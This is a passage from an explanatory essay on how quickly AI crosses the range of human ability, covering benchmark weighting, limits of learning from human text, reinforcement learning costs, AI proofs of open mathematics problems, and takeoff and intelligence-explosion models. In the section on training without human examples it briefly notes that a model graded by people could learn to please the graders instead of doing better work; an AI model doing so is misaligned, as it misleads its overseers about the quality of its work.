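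They apply this to IQ tests. In people, success at the puzzles may go with a wider range of abilities, but we have no reason to expect the same in a machine that works differently. TrackingAI's score of 125 would then measure how well models solve IQ puzzles and little else. By the same reasoning, a single silly mistake doesn't show that an AI lacks general intelligence, since people fall for optical illusions and nobody concludes that they lack it. Greenblatt made a similar point about trick questions. Asked in early 2025 whether two pounds of bricks weigh more than one pound of feathers, a model might answer that they weigh the same, because it had seen the familiar version of the riddle so often.

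Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right about the middle of the line, but comparisons at the ends don't depend on how we weight the tasks. An AI that beats the best human at every task is above the human range, and one that loses to the least able adult at every task is below it. Weights matter only when an AI wins at some tasks and loses at others, as every current model does. They can matter even when comparing one model with the next. In December 2026, *AI #197* described GPT-6.2 Astra as more intelligent than earlier models but worse in many of the ways that make a model useful.

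How much the objection weakens the estimates also depends on whether AI's abilities improve together. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 on all five exams in Greenblatt's table, so almost any weighting of those exams would show progress. But the gain could be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.9 SDs, depending on the weighting. "AI gains about one SD a year" is therefore a reasonable summary of exam results, but not a measurement of general intelligence.

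*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) raises a different problem, which would remain even if everyone agreed on the weights. To measure how fast AI is improving, we need a scale on which every point represents the same amount of improvement. Benchmarks show which of two models is better but not by how much. SDs do not solve this, because they describe how common a level of ability is among people. The step from +3 to +4 SD might take far more development effort than the step from 0 to +1, or far less.

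Lewis's objection undermines forecasts that divide five SDs by a yearly rate, since the later SDs may take longer than the earlier ones. It does not affect how we date a crossing that has already happened, because we only need to know when an AI first beat the people at the bottom of the range and when one first beat those at the top. We can find both dates by ranking AIs against people.

### Dating the crossing for an uneven AI

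A crossing of the whole human range needs a rule for combining skills that AI reaches at different times. Suppose general ability consisted of three skills, each of which AI took four years to cross:

| Skill | AI enters the human range | AI passes the best human |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2020 | 2024 |
| B | 2023 | 2027 |
| C | 2027 | 2031 |

If the crossing starts when AI enters the human range in its first skill and ends when it passes the best human in its last, it takes eleven years, from 2020 to 2031. If it starts only when AI has entered the range in every skill, it takes four years, from 2027 to 2031. When AI takes *w* years to cross the range in each skill and its entries are spread over *s* years, the crossing lasts *w* + *s* years by the first definition and *w* years by the second.

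This is one reason people can disagree about how fast the same AI is crossing the range. The estimates of two to five years from median to best are estimates of *w* for particular kinds of work. The spread *s* is much larger. Programs entered the human range in chess in about 1957 and still had not matched METR's researchers at designing tests in 2026, so by the longer rule the crossing has already taken about 70 years. By the shorter rule it may not have begun, because the best AI may still do worse than the least able healthy adult at some cognitive skill.

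The end date has the same problem. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect people to stay ahead at some things for as long as human minds work differently from AI. If they are right, and the crossing ends only when AI beats the best human at everything, it might never end, even if AI surpassed people in nearly all the work that mattered to them. A usable rule has to allow a few exceptions, as the definition of superintelligence does by requiring superiority in nearly all cognitive work.

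In the example, AI is never at a human level in all three skills at once, because by the time it enters the range in C, it has been above the best human in A for three years. The same is true whenever *s* is greater than *w*. This supports Chilson and Schwitzgebel's prediction that AI will become broadly capable without a phase in which its abilities resemble a person's overall. They draw on the philosopher Susan Schneider, who warns that anyone waiting for such a phase as a sign that superintelligence is near could be caught off guard.

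## Whether learning from human data keeps AI near human level

Language models learn mostly by predicting text that people wrote, so they may reach roughly human ability quickly and then slow down because they have nothing better to learn from. If so, the time AI spends in the human range depends more on how developers train it than on how much people differ in ability, and an AI trained another way might cross the range much faster.

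Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI alignment, argued this in 2025 in the discussion of Yudkowsky's revised view of the distance from village idiot to Einstein. He thought Yudkowsky explained the revision in roughly the same way. The 2026 forum essay that equates a tenfold increase in effective compute with 50 IQ points makes a similar case from the amount of data that training needs. Together, their argument has four premises:

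1. Developers train language models mainly to predict human text.
2. A model trained this way becomes about as able as the people who wrote the text.
3. Examples of ordinary work are plentiful, examples of the best work are scarce, and examples of better-than-human work do not exist.
4. Other ways of training are too expensive or too narrow to make up for the missing examples.

AI should then reach ordinary human ability quickly and improve slowly from there. Ruthenis wrote that anyone can collect ordinary people's writing by copying the internet, but that it is very hard to turn this writing into a dataset for training a model to imitate brilliant people.

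Developers start by training models on human text, which is called pretraining, but they now follow it with a lot of reinforcement learning. A chart from the AI company xAI suggested that by July 2025 it was using as much computation for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. Ruthenis acknowledged that language models are not pure imitators, but thought they shared the main weaknesses of imitation.

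### What a model can learn by predicting people

Predicting a text can take more ability than writing it. A chemist writing up an experiment only has to read the result off an instrument, while a model predicting that result has to know enough chemistry to work it out. The same model also has to predict what lawyers, cooks and chess players write, so it needs more knowledge than any one writer has.

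But training may not produce all of that ability, because a model can often reduce its errors more easily by learning common phrases. And even if the model could work out a better answer than the writer's, training rewards it for predicting what the writer wrote, including any mistakes.

A model can still outperform the people it imitates if their mistakes cancel out. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues showed this with chess in *Transcendence* (2024). They took games that people had played on the website Lichess in 2023, removed those by players above a chosen rating, and trained small language models to predict the next move from the written record. The models received no rules or board positions. One model trained on players rated up to 1000 and another trained on players rated up to 1300 both reached about 1500. By the Elo formula, a player rated 1000 would score about 5% of the points against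 one rated 1500. A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not surpass those players.

The improvement came from lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how a model chooses among its predictions. If the model gives move *i* a probability *p*ᵢ, then at temperature *T*:

chance of playing move *i* = *p*ᵢ^(1/*T*) ÷ the sum of *p*ⱼ^(1/*T*) over all moves *j*

Suppose 40% of weak players find the right move in some position, and 10% make each of six different mistakes. At a temperature of 1, the model copies those proportions and plays the right move 40% of the time. At 0.5 it plays the right move 73% of the time, and near zero almost always, as if the players had voted on the move. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a model at temperature 1 can't beat the best player in its data, because its play is an average of everyone's.

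Voting helps only if people make different mistakes. If the other 60% had all made the same mistake, the low-temperature model would make it every time. Zhang and colleagues found that the stronger groups' moves varied less, and they think this is why the third model didn't play better than the players in its data. A player rated 1000 plays like a 1500 player who makes random errors, but the difference between 1500 and 2000 players isn't just random errors.

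These models were small and played at a modest level, and the gain disappeared as the training games got better. The best people in a field probably make fewer errors that a vote could remove. Zhang and colleagues also warn that their results are not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of human experts.

Models can also draw on different people's knowledge. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed this in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* by training models on text from simulated experts who wrote about an invented world. When each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, a model trained on enough experts answered almost perfectly, if the experts wrote mostly about what they knew. Models did worse on questions that required combining facts no single expert knew together. A model got 34% of these right, compared with 20% for a simple guessing rule. When it wrote out the intermediate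 step, it got over 60% right.

Imitation can therefore make a model more reliable and much more widely informed than any of its sources. Abreu and colleagues did not study whether a model can discover a skill that none of its sources had by imitating them, which it would need to do to pass the best expert on a single hard problem.

### How scarce the best examples are

On the usual bell curve, about one person in 740 has an IQ above 145, so such people probably wrote only a small share of all text. The forum essay adds that the need for data keeps growing. Under a standard rule for training language models, the best amount of data rises with the square root of computation, so ten times the computation requires about 3.2 times the data. If computation grew tenfold each year, developers would need about 32 times as much data after three years, and the essay suggests that at least some of it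 would also have to be of higher quality.

A small share of all text can still be a lot of text. The offline library that Epoch AI gives to models working on open problems holds 476,000 papers in pure mathematics alone. Developers can also train more on their best sources. However, a paper usually presents the finished proof without the false starts, so it is a poor guide to how the mathematician found the proof.

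Some human writing also shows more ability than any person could show in one sitting. Several experts may spend years on a textbook, and a model that could write an equally good one in an hour would be far better than any of them at writing textbooks. But no text contains the solution to a problem nobody has solved, so a model needs some other source of feedback to learn to solve such problems.

### Training without human examples

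Reinforcement learning can supply that feedback when a computer can check the answers. The model makes many attempts at a problem, a program marks each one, and training makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely. Nobody has to show the model a solution, so it can learn one that no person has written down. It has to succeed occasionally, because if every attempt fails, the marks contain no information about which steps helped. Even if imitation has a ceiling, pretraining on human text helps by making the model good enough to succeed some of the time.

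Self-play, the method behind AlphaGo Zero, works in a similar way. The rules of the game determine who won, and the games stay at the right difficulty because the opponent improves along with the program. Self-play also produces examples so easily that developers have had little reason to make game programs learn from fewer games, as one participant in the 2025 discussion noted.

Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, gives mathematics something close to the rules of a game. Programmers can likewise run code to see whether it passes its tests. A developer who can run a thousand checks at a time can grade 86 million of a model's attempts a day if each check takes a second, but only a thousand a year if each takes a year, as it might for a medical treatment or a change in the law.

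Novels and philosophical arguments have no agreed check. Developers can ask people to grade a model's attempts, and because people often recognise better work than they can produce, this could take the model some way past human performance. But human grading is slow, and the model could learn to please the graders instead of doing better work. The forum essay therefore predicts that future AI will be much further above people in mathematics and programming than in geology, creative writing or urban planning.

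### What reinforcement learning costs

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argued in October 2025 that reinforcement learning improves language models very inefficiently. He started from OpenAI's published charts of o1's scores on AIME, the school mathematics competition. When o1 used 100 times as much computation to answer each question, its score rose from about 20% to 80%. When OpenAI put 100 times as much computation into reinforcement learning, the score rose only from about 33% to 66%. Each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning thus raised the score about half as much, so Ord inferred that matching the larger gain would take a 10,000-fold increase instead of a 100-fold one. Results for o1 and o3 on another version of AIME roughly agreed, with scores rising from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning.

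Ord then compared reinforcement learning with pretraining. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times as much pretraining as the last. Earlier estimates suggest that a model would need about 1,000 times as much computation per answer to improve by the same amount. Doubling those three orders of magnitude gives a factor of a million for reinforcement learning.

| Improvement | Pretraining | Computation per answer | Reinforcement learning |
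|---|---|---|---|
| From 20% to 80% on AIME | Not estimated | 100 times | 10,000 times |
| One GPT generation | 100 times | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times |

Scaling up reinforcement learning was still good value at first, because developers had been doing so little of it. If it starts at 1% of the cost of pretraining, a tenfold increase adds only about 9% to the total cost. Once it costs as much as pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5, from two times the cost of pretraining to eleven. Ord calculated that increasing reinforcement learning a further millionfold from xAI's level in July 2025 would take five years of the world's electricity production. He expected the inexpensive gains to run out soon after GPT-5, and most later progress from added computation to come from letting models work longer on each problem.

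The estimate is rough because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the computation axis of its o1 charts and the clearest evidence came from one kind of mathematics problem. Better algorithms could also reduce the computation that reinforcement learning needs. Ord accepted that reinforcement learning had taken other systems well past human level. His argument is therefore about how much computation it takes to go beyond human data, and it doesn't imply that AI has to stop at human level.

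### Whether progress has slowed

Greenblatt replied to Ruthenis that the predicted slowdown had not happened. After GPT-4, developers relied less on larger pretraining runs, yet METR's time horizons had grown at least as fast as before. He thought almost everything was improving fairly smoothly and nothing had clearly stalled. Later measurements support him, since the doubling time has fallen from about seven months to about four or less.

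Ruthenis answered that this was the wrong measure. He meant progress within a single training run, which takes a model from random output to roughly human ability without new ideas. After that, he said, people have to do research for each further improvement. He contrasted this with a method that could take a model from nothing to superhuman ability in one run, as AlphaGo Zero's did in Go. He had also suggested that a model's errors follow an S-shaped curve during training, which would fit a levelling-off, but he withdrew the point after looking it up. Another participant thought the two men agreed about the rate of progress but were judging it over different lengths of time.

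Greenblatt's measure is better for transit time, which is measured in calendar time rather than within a single training run. But METR mostly uses tasks that a computer can score, so its trend could stay the same even if progress slowed in work that is hard to check.

Continued progress doesn't refute Ord either. He predicted that models would increasingly improve by using more computation on each problem, and some of the most impressive results of 2026 used enormous amounts. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) reports that OpenAI ran 10,000 agents on one problem for 88 hours, equivalent to one agent working for about a century.

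### Mathematics beyond the human record

Open problems in mathematics are the most direct test of whether learning from human data keeps AI near human level, because a model can't have copied a proof from its training data if nobody had proved the result before. Models reached this point quickly. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, high-school mathematics was still challenging for them in mid-2024, and by the end of 2025 they were solving problems designed for top experts.

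*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tests AI models on 68 unsolved problems posed by Paul Erdős. The mathematician Thomas Bloom, who keeps a catalogue of Erdős's problems, chose the ones he considered most interesting and difficult from the 652 still unsolved. A solution to any of them would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Five models each had one attempt at every problem, with a budget of $300. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved two and the other four models solved none. With repeated attempts and larger budgets, Astra solved five, at a total cost of more than $220,000.

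By 29 October, 17 of the 68 problems had been solved by someone, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from a collection of more than 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. The training data for the models Epoch AI tested ended by June 2026, before any of the solutions existed.

Epoch AI accepts a proof only if a program confirms that it is valid and proves exactly the required statement. A mathematician still has to check that the statement in Lean means the same as the original problem (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Requiring Lean may also make models look worse than they are. An OpenAI model's solution to another Erdős problem took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical writing and 1.2 million lines in Lean.

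AI has also produced results on three of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The most thoroughly checked result is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Claude. The day after its release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the statement and the proof, which several independent checking programs had accepted. The Clay Institute still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), because its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Acceptance may take a while because the proof is 17 million lines long, and Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026)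 reports that even Alpöge does not yet understand all of it.

OpenAI's September result on the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, is less clear-cut. A study led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean proof does not match the accompanying paper, though Hansen thinks the Lean version does solve the problem (Hindustan Times, *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*). The Week's *Proof* (2026) reports that Alpöge and another mathematician, Tristan Buckmaster, accuse OpenAI of taking their unpublished work. OpenAI has denied all the allegations (Howlett, *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, 2026). If the accusation is right, the result is weaker evidence that AI can go beyond what people already know.

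The third result covers half of a problem about Yang-Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that on 10 November a committee of five physicists, convened by OpenAI, accepted a proof that the theory is mathematically sound. The committee had published the Lean version but not the 1,147-page written proof. The proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, believes ten people like Balaban would have finished the proof by the 1990s. He guesses the other half of the problem is "pretty far off", because there is no similar work for AI to build on.

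The Erdős and Riemann proofs show that AI isn't strictly limited to what people have already produced. Witten's comments suggest a weaker limit, in which AI gets furthest where people have already done much of the groundwork. A new proof also doesn't show that AI is better than the best mathematicians. Alpöge chose which approaches to explore, although he wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Another mathematician, Alessandro Maria Masullo, has written a 900-page draft proof of the same hypothesis without AI. Mathematicians are still working through it, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. If it is correct, at least one person could do what Claude and Alpöge did.

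All these results come from a field where computers can check the answers, so they are weak evidence about the rest of human work. *Understanding AI* raises the possibility that the models' ability doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and programming, and that they would struggle, for example, to plan a wedding.

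## What models of takeoff speed say about the crossing

AI systems now do part of the research that improves AI, so progress may speed up while AI is still within the human range. Takeoff models estimate how large that speedup would be. Most of them describe the top of the human range and abilities beyond it, because AI cannot do much of the research until it is nearly as good as human researchers.

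### Good, Bostrom and Christiano

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". He defined such a machine as one that far surpassed every person at every intellectual activity, so his argument starts after AI has left the human range. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues think the explosion may not follow, because each improvement to AI may be harder to find than the last, and even a brilliant machine may have to wait for steps it cannot speed up, such as training runs that take months.

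In Bostrom's model, a system's rate of improvement is its optimization power divided by its recalcitrance. Once the system does much of the work of improving itself, optimization power rises with its intelligence. Progress then accelerates if recalcitrance stays the same, but continues at a steady pace if recalcitrance rises just as fast as optimization power. The ratio applies at any level of ability, but it can't be used for forecasting until someone finds a way to measure both quantities.

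Christiano defines takeoff speed by the growth of world output, which economists already measure. In his slow takeoff, output doubles in four years, or grows about 19% a year. At recent growth rates a doubling takes more than twenty years, so even the slow takeoff would be very fast by historical standards. Alexander adds on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that gradual progress puts AI ahead of where it would be if it depended on a late breakthrough. But output also depends on how quickly firms adopt AI, so we can't infer from a growth rate where in the human range AI is.

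### From a fifth of jobs to all of them

In January 2023 Tom Davidson, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published a model that estimates the length of a takeoff in years. As Astral Codex Ten explains, the model ranks AIs by the effective compute used to train them. The length of the takeoff depends mainly on how much more effective compute an AI needs to do all human jobs than to do 20% of them, weighted by economic value. An AI counts as able to do a job if it is clever enough, even if it still lacks the necessary tools or robot body.

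Davidson put this gap at between one and nine orders of magnitude, with about four most likely. The upper end reflects an earlier estimate that human-level AI would take about 10^35 operations to train, whereas the best AI of 2022 had taken about 10^24 and was still far from doing 20% of jobs. The lower end comes from comparing human brains. If the least able people can do about a fifth of jobs, the gap might be no larger than the difference between their brains and those of the most able, which is less than one order of magnitude in size and number of neurons. This argument from similar brains is a weak guide here, because AI could already write better essays than some people but couldn't do most of their jobs.

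Davidson expected the computation behind the largest models to grow by about one order of magnitude a year at first. At that pace, AI would take four years to close a gap of four orders of magnitude. His central forecast is about three years, because progress speeds up. Impressive AI attracts more investment, which pays for larger training runs, and AI does a growing share of the research on software and chips. At the same average pace, a gap of one order of magnitude would take about nine months and a gap of nine nearly seven years, so most of the uncertainty about the length of the takeoff comes from the width of the gap.

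These three years cover most of the human range. AI starts near the level of the least able workers and ends up able to do every cognitive task as well as a human professional, which is still below the level of the best experts. Davidson guessed that AI would then take one to twelve months to far surpass people at nearly all cognitive tasks.

Davidson illustrated the speed of this last step with a rough calculation. Suppose 20,000 good researchers double the efficiency of AI software every two years, which takes 40,000 researcher-years. If improvements get harder to find, then by the time AI can do every job, the next doubling might take 100 times as much work, or four million researcher-years. But a tenth of the computing power that trained such an AI could run about 100 million copies of it. The copies would do that much work in about two weeks if none of their effort were wasted, and he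 allowed about a month.

For his estimate of one to twelve months, Davidson assumes only that AI makes software research more than ten times as fast. Software efficiency was doubling roughly once a year, so a tenfold speed-up would produce ten doublings in a year, or about three orders of magnitude. Greenblatt guesses that each order of magnitude adds 1.2 SDs, so this would add 3.6 SDs, which is not enough to take AI from the median professional past the best one. For Davidson's forecast to hold, the speed-up must be larger, or AI must already be well above the median at most tasks when it reaches professional level at its weakest. The second is quite likely, because AI's abilities are so uneven.

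The model has sixteen main parameters and about fifty others, and Alexander changed them to see whether the explosion would go away. It did when he assumed that extra researchers mostly get in one another's way, or that all other tasks must wait for those AI can't do. He thought both assumptions required values unlike those economists observe. But even after he put those two back to normal, a set of conservative values still removed the explosion.

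Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute object instead that someone may invent a kind of AI that works much better than deep learning, in which case its abilities wouldn't follow from the effective compute of earlier models. Davidson's model largely assumes this won't happen.

### When feedback outruns diminishing returns

A simpler equation shows when feedback makes progress accelerate and when it dies away. Cunningham and colleagues adapt it from a 1995 model of innovation by the economist Charles Jones:

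d*S*/d*t* ∝ *L*^λ × *S*^(1 − β)

Here *S* is the efficiency of AI software, or the useful work done per unit of computing power, and *L* is research effort. The exponent λ is less than 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work, so that doubling their number less than doubles the pace of progress. The exponent β measures how much harder it gets to find new ideas as software improves.

If we divide both sides by *S*, the growth rate of software efficiency is proportional to *L*^λ ÷ *S*^β. Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips do twice as much research, so *L* doubles along with *S*. The growth rate is then proportional to *S*^(λ − β), and it rises with each improvement if λ is greater than β. Researchers usually write this condition as a ratio, the return to research:

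*r* = λ / β, with accelerating growth if *r* is greater than 1

For example, if λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, then *r* is 1.2. When software efficiency doubles, the extra research labour multiplies its growth rate by 2^0.6, or 1.52, and the greater difficulty of finding ideas divides it by 2^0.5, or 1.41. The growth rate therefore rises by about 7%, and the next doubling takes about 7% less time. If this pattern continued indefinitely, efficiency would become infinite after about 15 times the length of the first doubling, though real software would reach some limit before then.

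Whether *r* is above or below 1 matters less over a limited stretch of progress. With *r* at 1.2, ten doublings, or a thousandfold gain, take about 7.5 times as long as the first doubling. If β is 0.75 instead, *r* is 0.8, each doubling takes about 11% longer than the last, and ten take almost 17 times as long as the first. If the first doubling took a month, software would improve a thousandfold in about eight months with *r* at 1.2 and about seventeen with *r* at 0.8. If the first doubling took six months, the same gain would take almost four years even with *r* at 1.2.

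The equation doesn't apply to most of the human range, because *L* grows in step with *S* only once AI does all the research itself. By then AI must be close to the best human researchers, at least in AI research.

### Estimates of the return to research

Nobody observes λ and β directly, but if software efficiency and research effort have both grown steadily, we can estimate *r* by dividing one growth rate by the other. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimates that the efficiency of running AI on a fixed task has grown about 2.5-fold a year and that research staff have grown about 2.4-fold:

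*r* = ln 2.5 / ln 2.4 ≈ 1.07 (before rounding the inputs)

Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, compares this with earlier estimates. One is from Eth and Davidson's 2025 report for Forethought, *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* Others are from Davidson and Thomas Houlden, from Ege Erdil and colleagues, and from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill.

| Estimate | Type of software | Central value of *r* | Range |
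|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | None given | 1 to 4 |

Four of the six ranges include values both above and below 1. Chess has the lowest central value, so if general AI resembles chess, progress from software research alone would slow down rather than explode.

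In a February 2026 post for Epoch AI, Ho argued that some of these estimates are too low because they assume that the computation needed for a given result falls by a factor of three each year. His best guess is a factor of ten, with a plausible range of two to fifty. If research effort is unchanged, replacing three with ten would roughly double *r*. Ho also says that all the estimates could be too high because they ignore how much software progress has depended on larger training runs.

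### Whether computing power holds research back

AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas as well as to train the final model. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent about 90% of its research computation in 2024 on experiments and other work that didn't directly produce a released model. If AI multiplied the number of researchers a thousandfold but not the number of chips, most of the new researchers might spend their time waiting for results.

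The severity of this problem depends on how easily thinking can replace experiments, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Suppose, for illustration, that labour and computing power have equal weight in research. If σ is 1, a hundred times as much labour makes research ten times as productive, and adding more labour can raise productivity without limit. If σ is about 0.67, the value implied by Davidson's bottleneck parameter, even unlimited labour makes research only four times as productive.

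*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) shows that if σ is below 1, software alone can produce an explosion only if each advance makes the next so much easier that a fixed number of human researchers could have produced one too. If σ is 1 or more, an explosion is possible. Cunningham and colleagues describe the paper's attempt to measure σ as inconclusive, and Tadepalli says its estimates range from no substitution at all to easy substitution.

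Even without an explosion, a fourfold gain in research productivity could make the rest of the crossing much quicker.

Eth and Davidson considered two possible limits on a runaway feedback loop, the months it takes to train a model from scratch and the cost of experiments. They concluded that both have possible workarounds, so the loop could still happen. One is that researchers might learn more from small experiments. But small experiments can mislead, because some improvements work much better in large models. Ho describes a study that compared the transformer with an older kind of network. The transformer was about 6 times as efficient at one level of training computation and 26 times as efficient at 30 times that level. Extrapolated to the scale of modern models, the total efficiency gain was more than 20,000-fold, and most of it came from two changes, the transformer and a better balance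 between model size and training data.

If this is typical, much of what looks like a steady flow of new ideas is a few old ideas yielding larger gains as training runs grow. Research with a fixed amount of computing power would then improve AI more slowly than past progress would lead us to expect. The study is weak evidence for such a large conclusion, since its experiments stopped five orders of magnitude short of the scale in question. Much software progress may also come from better training data, which AI might be able to produce without larger training runs.

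Ho expects automated research to speed AI up, but he thinks limited computing power will probably prevent a dramatic acceleration. He gives about a 15% chance that software efficiency would rise by five orders of magnitude in one year.

### The first year after full automation

Greenblatt expects much more software progress in the Redwood Research essay on effective compute. His median guess is six orders of magnitude in the first year after an AI company fully automates its research, if the company goes as fast as it can. He counts research as fully automated when removing all but five or ten of the people would slow it by less than 5%.

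His guess of 1.2 SDs per order of magnitude gives:

6 × 1.2 = 7.2 SDs

In Greenblatt's scenario, AI starts the year about half a standard deviation (SD) below the best human in AI research and one SD below the best human in other research. It ends the year about six SDs above the best human, or eleven above the median member of a profession. Greenblatt thinks human variation probably extends no further than seven to nine SDs above the median, so no person could match such an AI even in a far larger population.

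Only the first 0.5 to 1 SD of this progress falls within the human range. If AI improved at a steady 0.6 SDs a month, it would pass the best people in about one to two months. It would already have crossed the rest of the range, from the least able adult to nearly the best researcher, before this progress began.

The estimate of six SDs above the human range depends on how we extrapolate beyond the best human. If we extrapolate by rank instead, the same six orders of magnitude would make AI about as good as the best person from a million Earths. On a bell curve, that is only a little more than two SDs above the best person on ours. Greenblatt prefers six SDs because the best Go programs are so far beyond people that a comparison with more Earths stops making sense. He also warns that in some fields, extra ability could quickly become less useful above the human range.

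His second calculation uses years of progress. Suppose AI progressing at the normal pace takes two years to go from matching an AI company's median employee to matching its best few researchers, a gap of about three SDs. If the first year of automated research produces five years of normal progress, AI improves by two and a half times that gap, or 7.5 SDs. This only weakly confirms the earlier figure of 7.2, because the five years and the six orders of magnitude are two ways of stating the same guess about how much research would speed up.

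The second method also has to allow for AI speeding up research before fully automating it. In the *AI 2027* scenario, for example, progress has already accelerated considerably by the time AI surpasses human programmers. If AI takes one year to go from the level of the median employee to that of the best few while progress runs at three times its normal pace, crossing that gap takes three years of normal progress. Another five years of normal progress would then add about five SDs instead of 7.5.

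Forethought argues that change around human level will be fast, based on the quantity of AI research rather than its quality. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total thinking done by AI is growing more than 500 times as fast. If AI did 1% as much research as people and its output grew 25-fold a year, it would do a quarter as much as people after one year and about six times as much after two. This requires current trends to continue, but it doesn't depend on self-sustaining feedback.

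But it adds up the work of AI systems and people as if enough weak researchers could replace a strong one. Tadepalli objects that this would mean enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. If they can't, AI has to get close to the top of the human range before running many AI systems makes much difference to the hardest research.

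### How strong the feedback was in 2026

Anthropic has published several measures of how much AI helps its researchers. Cunningham and colleagues report that the company's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Staff estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, made them about four times as productive. Anthropic also compared Claude's research decisions with those of its researchers. Its 2025 models made the better decision half the time, and Mythos Preview 64% of the time.

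The comparison of decisions is the best guide to where AI stands in the human range. Winning 64% of the time is a lead of about 100 Elo points, so on these decisions Claude went from level with Anthropic's researchers to slightly ahead in about a year. But choosing well between options is only part of research. More lines of code don't necessarily mean better AI, and people often overestimate how much a tool helps them. A 2025 experiment with experienced programmers found that AI slowed them down.

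Cunningham and colleagues use the fourfold figure to test whether AI progress could sustain its own acceleration without more researchers or computing power. They measure ability with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and multiply three quantities:

return to research × gain in research effort per index point × index points gained per unit of software progress > 1

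They put the return to research at about 1, because software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. Past models suggest the last quantity is about 6.5. Feedback therefore sustains itself if each index point makes research at least about 15% (1/6.5) more productive.

The index rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. If research productivity quadrupled over that period, it grew by about 9% per point (1.09^16 ≈ 4). Growth of 15% per point would have required productivity to rise more than ninefold. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" to sustain an acceleration, but appear to be getting stronger.

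This conclusion depends on the return to research. If software efficiency grew tenfold a year, as Ho guesses, and research inputs still tripled, the return would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, so the 9% would be high enough. But Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. Research also depends on computing power, so a gain in what people get done isn't the same as a gain in research. Research inputs may also be growing faster than assumed, which would lower the return and raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computation spent on AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

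AI could therefore be slightly above or below the threshold at which the loop sustains itself, but even a loop below the threshold can speed up the crossing. METR's estimate that Anthropic's models improved about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before is consistent with a moderate effect of this kind, although more spending could also explain it.

Tadepalli's model splits the same question into two conditions. AI has to become able to do a larger share of research tasks, and to do them with less computing power. If only the share grows, a fixed number of chips has to cover more and more tasks, while if only efficiency grows, the tasks that still need people limit the overall pace. In his main case, unlimited AI labour could make research at most about 1.8 times as productive when AI can do 20% of the tasks, about 6 times when it can do half, and about 370 times when it can do 90%.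 Most of the possible speed-up therefore comes at the end of automation, when AI is near the top of the human range in the skills that research needs.

Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of METR's time horizon automates about 60% of the research work that still needs people. At that rate, three doublings would reduce people's share of the work from half to about 3%. He bases the estimate on METR's time horizons and task lengths because he has no list of research tasks to use. Anthropic has divided its research into 378 categories and rated how far AI has automated each one, but it publishes only the totals.

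In Tadepalli's main estimates, AI's ability to take over tasks is growing more than three times as fast as an explosion requires, while efficiency is growing barely fast enough. In simulations that varied all the inputs, both conditions held 49% of the time. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because he chose the inputs to cover the published evidence. He also leaves out limits from training and experiments, and including them would make an explosion less likely.

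He may be too confident about how quickly AI takes over tasks. His calculation assumes that the length of task AI can do reliably grows as fast as the length it can do half the time. METR found this on its own tasks, but at OpenAI the 50% time horizon in real research more than doubled between March and October 2026, while the 80% time horizon barely grew. A research task isn't really automated if someone has to check the AI's work and redo half of it.

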